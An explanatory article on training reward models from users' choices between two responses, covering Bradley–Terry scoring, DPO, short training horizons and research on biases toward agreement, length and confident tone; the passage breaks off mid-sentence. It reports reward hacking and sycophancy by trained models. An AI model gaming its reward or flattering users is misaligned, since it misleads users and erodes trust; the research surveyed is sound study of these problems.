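# Training reward models on users' choices between two responses, and how those choices differ from helpfulness over a whole interaction

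## How a choice between two responses becomes a training signal

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. It uses a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write a reply, the program draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The draw is partly random, so the same conversation can produce two quite different replies.

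Developers first train an assistant's network to predict text from the web and other large collections. At this stage, the network may well continue a question with more questions, because texts often go on that way. The developers then train it on example conversations with good answers, written by people. Next, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the more helpful one, and the developers adjust the network so that it produces more of what people pick. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

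Users choose between two responses before either has had any consequences. What they want from an assistant is mostly a later result, such as a laptop that works again or a sound decision about a job, and getting there may take ten messages or months of coming back. The response that looks better on the screen may not be the one that leaves the user better off, and the details of the training procedure determine which of the two the assistant learns to write.

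### From the screen to a stored record

Suppose a user asks why a laptop is slow, the assistant suggests a restart, and the user replies that the restart did not help. From this conversation history, the software samples two responses, each a single message from the assistant. One gives instructions for reinstalling the operating system, and the other asks which programs were open at the time. The user reads both and clicks on one, and the software stores the history, the chosen response and the rejected response. This is a response-level comparison, a choice between two responses to the same history made before the conversation continues.

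The person choosing usually has little guidance. Nathan Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) is a rare public example of what annotators read. Annotators use a slider from 1 to 8 to mark which response is more helpful, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". An annotator who thinks the two responses are tied still has to favor one by picking 4 or 5.

Most of the gradation in annotators' ratings disappears before training. Lambert reports in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone reduces the ratings to a chosen and a rejected response. A choice the annotator agonised over can therefore end up with the same record as one made at a glance.

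### Who makes the choice

Paid annotators supply much of the data. A developer hires them directly or through a contractor, writes instructions and checks their work. The annotators often judge responses to messages somebody else wrote, and have to guess what that person wanted. Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the buyer and supplier work out what they want.

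Users of a product also make such choices, in the middle of their own work. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, a site where people try out its models, describes "Inline Preference Voting": now and then a user sees two responses side by side and picks one. Google then records the conversation history, both responses and the vote, along with technical details such as which model wrote what. ChatGPT has put a similar question to its users. These people know what they wanted, which the hired annotator does not, but nobody has trained them to judge and they may just want to get on. (A thumbs-up on a single response is a different kind of data, since it compares nothing.)

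The chooser can also be another language model, standing in for a person. The developer gives it a prompt containing the history and both responses, and it answers "1" or "2". One sample prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows a question from Reddit with two answers and tells the model to predict which answer readers are more likely to upvote, so the target is still a human choice. AI judges are cheap and quick, but they have their own biases. For example, a judge may favour whichever response is in a particular position, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, ran every pair through Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro twice, with the order swapped the second time.

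### How the method reached chatbots

RLHF began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a good score. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip showed the better behaviour. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. They fitted a function to predict the contractors' choices, then used a learning algorithm to train the agent to score well on that function. An agent learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time spent comparing clips.

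Researchers soon applied the method to language. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. 61% of the time, people preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the posts' authors. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

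Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to a wide range of requests and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons. Annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their measure was limited because the contractors were not the people who had sent the prompts and could have misread what those people intended.

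ChatGPT followed in the same year. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it took conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected choices during conversations for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they wanted help with. At every turn (one user message and the response to it), they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness data contained about 118,000 in total. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

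This arrangement is closer to real use than judging responses to strangers' prompts, because the person who chose a response had to continue the conversation from it for the next few turns. But the training did not use this. Bai and colleagues split each conversation into separate records, and crowdworkers could not revise an earlier choice they came to regret.

### From choices to scores

Users' choices cannot train an assistant directly, because the assistant will produce responses that nobody has compared. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that takes a conversation history and a response and outputs a single number. They usually build it by copying a language model and replacing the last layer with one that produces this number.

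The link between numbers and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the textbook, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

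where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, their strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49. A's share of the total is 3.32/4.81, or 69%, so the reward model predicts that about 69 people in 100 would choose A.

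Training then compares the prediction with what the person did. The penalty for a single record, its loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the person chose A and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if they chose B. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, and a less expected choice pushes harder on the gap between the scores. The push is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 0.69 in the opposite direction when they choose B. If 69 of every 100 people choose A, these pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8.

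The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better off the response leaves them. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer a response because its layout is a little tidier. The fitted gap is then log 99, or about 4.6, however little the tidier layout helps. If another response would save the user a week of work, but only 60 people in 100 recognise it as better, the gap is about 0.4.

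The scores also have no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to both gives A 101.2 and B 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the prediction is still 69% and both possible losses are unchanged. In symbols, (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B) for any c. The added amount can differ between histories, because no record compares responses to different histories. The reward model will output scores at some level for every history, but the choices don't determine which level is right. Developers fix one by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that answers written by their annotators had an average score of zero.

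A reward model therefore cannot learn from these choices whether a response is good in absolute terms. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had often offered two answers that were both totally wrong and still asked the user to pick one. If the user picks the less wrong answer, it enters the data as the chosen response, just as an excellent one would.

Within these limits, the models fit the choices fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators whose other choices were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by annotators who had contributed none, compared with 50% for random guessing. Bai and colleagues checked whether the predicted percentages matched how often people chose each response. They found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, though less so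 for responses with high scores.

### Training the assistant against the scores

The developers can now train the assistant without asking a person about every response. In this setting, researchers call the assistant the policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a history x. The developers draw a history from a large stock, let the policy write a response, and score it with the reward model. A learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their collected conversations and had a language model write 369,000 more.

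The quantity to maximise is the expected score minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses generated by the current policy. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy moves away from π₀. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

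Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason matters because a reward model only approximates human choices, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and also scored it with the other. The two scores rose together up to about 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the reward model used for training giving the higher scores. This is a mild form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

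With a fixed reward model, the best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model wrote only A or B from the example above, each half the time. With β = 1 the trained policy writes A 69% of the time, exactly the rate at which people choose it. With β = 0.1 it writes A more than 99.9% of the time. A preference that nearly a third of people do not share has become what practically everyone gets. The missing zero point makes no difference here either: adding a constant to every score for a given history changes Z(x) by the same factor and leaves the policy as it was.

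One of two common shortcuts is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from this formula. DPO uses β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss, so it doesn't require a separate reward model. Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones over a stored set of comparisons, without sampling new responses.

In best-of-N sampling, the software draws N responses to the same conversation history, scores each with the reward model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the assistant's weights. Bai and colleagues called the method rejection sampling and mostly used N = 16.

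### Where the episode ends

Reinforcement learning is a general method for training an agent whose actions have delayed effects. A chess program can sacrifice a piece because its objective counts the result of the game. The designer chooses the horizon, which is how far ahead an action's effects count. In RLHF for assistants, designers have usually made it as short as possible.

The objective above contains a history x and a response y, but nothing that comes after y. Stiennon and colleagues state in a footnote that each episode ends when the policy outputs the summary's final token. This is reasonable for a summary, which has no next turn. Ouyang and colleagues kept the arrangement for an assistant that answers requests of all kinds. They describe a "bandit environment", in which the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and collects a reward, and the episode ends. In their survey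 *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write this one-step episode as T = 1 and call it a degenerate case of the general problem.

Bai and colleagues also trained on one response at a time, even though their data included conversations of many turns. Their policy received the whole history up to some user message and wrote one response to it. They planned to train over several turns in later work, but noted that somebody would have to write the user's side. A simulator can compute a robot's next position automatically, whereas the next state of a conversation depends on what a person says, and people can't type replies fast enough for a training run of several hundred thousand responses.

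An objective for the whole conversation would be something like r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + …, where the second history x₂ contains the first response y₁ and the user's reply to it. y₁ would then get credit or blame for the situation it led to. Under the usual objective, x₂ may well appear in training, but only as a separate prompt drawn from the existing set, with its text already fixed. The policy can therefore learn to respond well in both good and bad situations, but it gets no reward for bringing about a good one.

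In the slow laptop example, the question about open programs earns whatever score the reward model gives a question at that point in the conversation. The objective has no term for whether the user's answer would have revealed the cause and solved the problem one turn later. Later turns can affect the score only if annotators anticipate them. An annotator who expects the question to help may prefer it, and the reward model can learn that preference. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT listed as a limitation that the model usually guessed what a user meant by an ambiguous query, when ideally it would have asked. OpenAI did not give a cause, and annotators' tastes could explain the guessing as well as the short horizon could.

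The original method did not have this restriction. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over a long run of actions, even though people had judged only clips of a second or two. An agent could therefore accept a low reward at one moment if it led to higher rewards later. When researchers moved RLHF from robots to text, they still used judgements of short segments but no longer maximised the sum of rewards over a long run.

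### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons are no longer the only source of training signal. In mathematics and programming, developers can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on the code, and reward the model for passing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists these verifiable rewards alongside RLHF and a newer approach in which an AI judge marks responses against written criteria. Comparisons remain useful for the many tasks that have no correct answer to check against. Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and gives the choice between two poems as an example.

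NVIDIA's published recipes for its open Nemotron models combine comparisons from several sources. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model for its RLHF stage was trained on HelpSteer3, a set of annotated comparisons; votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models; and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports using 82,000 pairs, including two HelpSteer sets of about 10,000 and 40,000 examples. The developers generated further pairs by getting a strong model to give a bad response, for instance with a slightly off-topic prompt, and pairing it with a good response from a weaker model. They did this because the bad responses would otherwise have been too easy to spot.

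*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several works in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. Generative reward models do more reasoning before scoring, but their input is still a conversation history, a user request and two candidate responses, and they still score only the responses.

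It is hard to say how far the leading closed models follow the same pattern. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the modern pipeline, and very few developers release both their data and the method behind them. OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a written standard for how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot trace how it shapes the data or how the data shape the model. There is commercial evidence that human choices have kept their value. Lambert reports that in 2026 Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million, within about eight months of starting to sell side-by-side tests to companies. However, those companies are paying for evaluation, so the revenue does not show how much training relies on such votes.

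Longer horizons have meanwhile become common in training agents, which are models that search, run code and use other tools over many steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical reward for agents as one given for completing the task, such as passing a program's tests, sometimes with smaller rewards for progress along the way. Ordinary conversations rarely end in a result that is so easy to check. Li and colleagues found that the widely used preference datasets for conversation still consist mainly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last response, because asking people to compare two whole conversations costs far more.

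## What a user's choice between two responses records

A stored comparison shows which response a user picked, but not why. Suppose a user asks for a one-page cover letter and sees two versions. She may pick the one she enjoys reading, the one that gets her work history right, the one that fits on a single page, or the one she thinks most likely to get her an interview. These are all reasonable interpretations of "which is more helpful?", and the stored comparison would look the same for each.

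These readings require different knowledge. She can tell which letter she likes by reading both, and she can check their length against her request and their facts against her work history. But people often ask assistants about things they don't know, and then they can't easily judge which response is correct. To judge which letter will help her application most, she has to predict how an employer will respond, which she can't learn from what's on the screen.

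People give a fairly small number of reasons for preferring one response to another. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted these reasons into 21 categories and tested the list on 50 people, who looked at pairs of responses from Arena, the public website for comparing chatbots. They needed "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time. But a user's click doesn't record which category of reason applied.

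A choice can also only record a difference between the two responses shown. If both are finished letters, the choice can't record that the user would rather have answered a question first. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a student asks whether a visa allows part-time work. One response wrongly says yes, without hedging. The other says it probably doesn't and suggests asking the immigration office. The second response will keep the student out of trouble, but the first is more pleasant to read and gives the plain answer the student wanted. A student who doesn't know the rule can judge the responses by little except how sure they sound.

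Developers can instruct annotators on how to decide such cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for one of NVIDIA's datasets. Annotators should first consider how well a response follows instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. They should search the internet when unsure of a fact, and prefer the response that expresses uncertainty if a question has no definite answer. An annotator who followed these guidelines would look up the visa and choose the hedged response because it is right. A student using a chatbot has no such guidelines and may not check.

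In another case, a user asks for a speech for a colleague's leaving party. One response is a complete speech, and the other asks how well the user knows the colleague and whether the speech should be funny. The user can have the complete speech now, while the questions may lead to a much better one two minutes later, or waste the user's time if any decent speech would do. NVIDIA's guidelines seem to favour the complete speech, since asking questions does not yet carry out the instruction, and none of the four criteria covers what a response makes possible next.

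### Agreement with the user

Researchers can recover some of the missing reasons by looking for patterns across many choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then fitted

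P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

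Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 misconceptions, each stated by an imaginary user. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each agreeing response from 4,096 samples for its high score, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

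A preference for agreement can be reasonable, since a user who is right should be told so. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both the validity of the user's claim and how far each response endorsed it. The model's judgment of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched that of the majority of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user than the other response did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

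| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' data) | Crowdworkers | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, much of the preference for agreement came from users who were right, which weakens the claim that people reward flattery. In Arena, however, the preference for agreement was strongest when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter.

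Even harmless choices can train a reward model to favor agreement too much. If most users in the data are right, agreement predicts their choices well, and the reward model may still reward it when a user is wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for this, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. They took questions that each model got right and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The wrong answer then received the highest score between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The 63% came from the one older model, but a recent one reached 58%.

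### Length and layout

People only slightly prefer longer responses, but a model trained on their choices can learn to write much longer ones. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer response. It predicted only 55.7% of human choices in WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. After PPO training on those choices, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward.

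Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Its answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. AI judges picked the winners, and they may favour longer answers themselves. Longer answers can also contain more useful content, so some of the gain may be genuine.

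Later developers curated their data to remove this bias, and some overcorrected. Fein and colleagues gave reward models correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each in a concise version and a version nearly three times as long. The older model scored the long versions higher, but several newer models scored them lower, sometimes by enough to rank a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

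*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers suppress length alone, training pressure can shift to other features that predict choices, most likely agreement and expressed confidence. It also cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in large crowdsourced votes, so the preference for longer responses may well affect public leaderboards too.

Layout also affects which response people choose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to change one feature at a time and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and AI judges differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The reward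 models mostly matched people's choices on lists but differed from them more than half the time on vague responses and jargon, so some reward model biases do not reflect human preferences.

AI judges also favoured flattering responses about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. A developer who replaces users with an AI judge may therefore add a preference for flattery that the users did not have.

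### Confident tone

The visa example depends on whether people can judge a response accurately despite its confident tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

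Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, which could partly be because better responses also sound more assertive. The crowdworkers rated responses rather than choosing between them, but they saw two at a time. Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators look for shortcuts, and checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a tone.

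Recent reward models have the same weakness. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models they tested tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding sure whether or not it is right.

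The researchers could reduce this bias and the length bias by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked the feature and subtracting it. The method failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

### Choosing compared with rating

Developers could instead ask people to score each response separately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, then said which of the two was better and by how much, with no option to call a tie. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

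Seeing two responses together reveals small differences, such as a step that only one explanation includes. But some of these may hardly matter. Under the guidelines, annotators had to pick the shorter response if everything else was equal, so a consistent preference could just reflect that rule.

Overall, the two methods agreed well in this dataset. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and choices independently and found much less agreement, with the two disagreeing on 58% of 500 pairs.

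Differences in study design probably explain much of this gap. NVIDIA's annotators rated and chose within one task, which encourages consistency. Bansal and colleagues counted a tie under one method and a winner under the other as a disagreement. Their annotators also gave many responses the top score, so tied ratings were likely. The pairs on which the two methods disagreed were closer in quality than the rest. Still, people sometimes applied different standards, rating the denser response higher and then choosing the more accurate one.

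Comparing responses side by side introduces its own distortions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that judges are more likely to favour a particular position or a longer response when they compare responses. Choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A user may not notice that a response is plain or short until they see a longer one beside it.

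The main advantage of choices over ratings is that people don't need a common scale. One annotator may rate two responses 5 and 4 while another rates them 3 and 1, though both think the first is better. If an annotator's score is a + b × quality, where a and b vary by annotator and b is positive, then a and b affect the ratings but not which response scores higher. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) adds that people find comparing easier than scoring and give more consistent answers over time.

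*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a direct test in which five art experts judged paintings rather than chatbot responses. Their rankings agreed better when they came from comparisons than from scores, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

Ratings still carry information that a choice alone does not. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and one trained on choices alone scored 91.5. Training on choices gave 92.7 when the researchers multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. Training the ratings model further on these weighted choices raised its score to 93.7.

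### Who does the choosing

There seem to be no public figures on how many users of ChatGPT or similar products answer when two responses appear, how many ignore the question, and how many click either response just to dismiss it. Skipping the question leaves no comparison, and people with an urgent problem may well skip it more often than people who are browsing. The data would then underrepresent those who most need the assistant to work. Lambert lists as open questions whether judgements made at work transfer to end users and whether paid and volunteer judges differ.

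A product also usually has only one person judge each pair. NVIDIA had several annotators judge each pair, and it discarded 10% of pairs because their answers were too far apart and another 22% because the answers averaged out to no preference. In Bansal and colleagues' data, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. A developer can't tell from a single click whether the user had a clear preference or found the responses about equal, or whether the choice reflects needs that other users don't share.

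An outside judge has to guess some of what the user knows, but may have more time to check facts and has less reason to want a particular answer. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the crowdworkers were judging responses to somebody else's misconception. People who held the belief themselves might have chosen the response that agreed with it more often.

The Arena figures fit this suspicion. Visitors there judge responses to their own messages, and they favoured validation most strongly when they were wrong about moral or personal matters. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way. But the datasets also differ in their messages and models, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of judging one's own case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task also matters, because Arena voters may simply pick a favourite while Community Alignment annotators may think more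 about values.

### Why developers use comparisons anyway

Despite these faults, comparisons avoid a limit of imitation, which is that a model copying human answers learns only from what its annotators can write. Lambert notes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. They can also choose quickly, and the contractors who trained the backflipping agent needed only a few seconds per choice.

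In the early work on summaries and on InstructGPT, training on comparisons helped small models outperform much larger ones. Length and tone probably don't explain all of that improvement, because anyone can see from a response whether it follows the instruction at all.

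## Why the better response need not make the better conversation

A person comparing two responses can see whether each one follows the instruction. They often cannot see where it will lead. The main argument against training on response-level comparisons has three premises:

1. The person choosing sees the two responses but not what comes after them.
2. How much a response helps depends partly on what comes after it.
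3. Training treats the score of a response as its whole payoff.

If all three hold, training will favour responses that look complete over responses that lead to a better conversation. This matters when a response can look good and still lead the conversation away from what the user needs, as when the assistant has to guess what the user meant. It doesn't matter when someone asks for the capital of Peru, because they want one word and will probably not write again.

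Assistants behave roughly as the argument predicts. *Knowing but Not Showing*, a 2026 paper on ambiguous questions, found that models could recognise the ambiguity but typically answered directly more than 95% of the time, and hardly ever asked what the user meant. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this results from how annotators compare responses. Annotators who see only the conversation so far can't easily tell how useful a question would be, so they may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier findings that training on preferences can make a model worse at asking follow-up questions. Those findings fit this explanation, but annotators might also simply dislike being asked questions.

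### Value, advantage and three longer horizons

To state the argument exactly, let x be the conversation history and y a response to it. The value of the response is the benefit the user can expect from the whole interaction if the assistant gives y now:

Q(x, y) = average of (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …).

Here b₁ is what the user gains from this response, b₂ what they gain from the next one, and so on. Wasted time counts as a negative gain. The average is over the user's possible replies and the assistant's possible responses to them, so the value of a response depends on how good the assistant's later responses will be.

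Let V(x) be the value of the best response available. The advantage of a response is then

advantage(x, y) = Q(x, y) − V(x),

which is zero for the best response and negative for the rest. A response with an advantage of −0.2 leaves the user 0.2 worse off, on average, than the best one would have.

If the sum in Q stops after b₁, it counts the response alone. There are three longer horizons, and each can favour a different response. Take the user who wants a cover letter:

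- **The rest of the conversation.** A question about the job may lead to a better letter two messages later.
- **The outcome after the conversation.** She wants an interview. If she lacks a qualification that the employer requires, the most useful response may be to say so, even though she leaves without a letter.
- **Many conversations.** If she applies for jobs every month, an explanation of how to structure a letter could save her more time than any single letter. If she applies once in ten years, it probably won't.

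Benefits that appear later are harder to observe. Anyone can read the rest of a conversation, but somebody has to ask her again weeks later to learn about the interview.

### A request with two readings

Suppose users ask an assistant to plan a week in Georgia, where 60% of them mean the country and 40% mean the American state. The assistant can answer with a plan for the country or ask which Georgia the user means.

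The plan is worth 1 to the 60% of users who meant the country and 0.6 to the other 40%, who have to correct the assistant and wait for a second plan. Its average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The question delays everyone briefly and is worth 0.9 to all of them. So the question is better on average, and the plan has an advantage of −0.06.

Annotators who don't know which Georgia the user meant, and who judge only the text in front of them, will pick the plan over the clarifying question, because the user asked for a plan and the question doesn't yet provide one.

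The plan would still win 60% of the choices even if the users themselves chose and knew exactly how each conversation would go. Those who meant the country would prefer the plan, because 1 is more than 0.9, and those who meant the state would prefer the question, because 0.9 is more than 0.6. Each choice records which response a user prefers but not by how much, so the choices don't show that the first group would lose only 0.1 by getting the question while the second would lose 0.3 by getting the plan.

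A reward model fitted to these choices scores the plan higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a weak penalty on moving away from the starting model (β = 0.1), an assistant that initially wrote each response half the time would write the plan 98% of the time after training.

Noise in users' choices can help, because people with more at stake choose more consistently, so the size of their loss affects the totals. Suppose each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, picking the plan with probability σ(k × difference in value), where k measures how decisive people are. With k = 1, users who meant the country pick the plan σ(0.1) = 52.5% of the time, and the others pick it σ(−0.3) = 42.6% of the time. Overall, users pick the plan 48.5% of the time, so the question wins.

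| How the users choose | Meant the country: pick the plan | Meant the state: pick the plan | Plan's share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight, no noise | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Perfect foresight, but 20% click the wrong response | 80% | 20% | 56.0% |
| Bradley–Terry noise, k = 1 | 52.5% | 42.6% | 48.5% |
| Bradley–Terry noise, k = 20 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 52.9% |

The second row shows that careless clicks shrink the plan's lead without reversing it if they are equally common in both groups. A reversal requires that errors become rarer as the stakes rise and that people not be too decisive. In this example, the plan takes the lead again once k passes about 16.

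### What pooled choices leave out

The Georgia example is an instance of a general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies choices that depend on hidden context, which is anything the reward model never sees, such as who the judge is or what the user meant. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of these choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With only two responses, this is a majority vote.

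One example from the research is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Leaving the grant out benefits each of these users slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college. Users' choices therefore favour leaving it out, even though mentioning it has the higher average value across all users.

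Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the votes and the averages give the same ranking if the hidden differences affect every response in the same random way, except under some unusual distributions. Clarifying questions tend to violate this condition, because a question is worth about the same to everyone, whereas a direct answer is worth a lot to some users and much less to others.

They also proved that no method can always recover the average values from such choices, even with unlimited data. In the Georgia example, suppose that correcting the assistant were easier, so that the plan was worth 0.8 to users who meant the state. The plan's average value would rise to 0.92, making it the better response. But every user with perfect foresight would still choose as before, so no algorithm could distinguish the two situations from their choices.

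This theorem covers choices that follow each person's values exactly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, let each person choose with Bradley–Terry noise instead, and asked how much average benefit a training method can lose in the worst case. If each user gives a single comparison and benefits lie between 0 and 1, then for any method there is some population in which the best policy delivers at least

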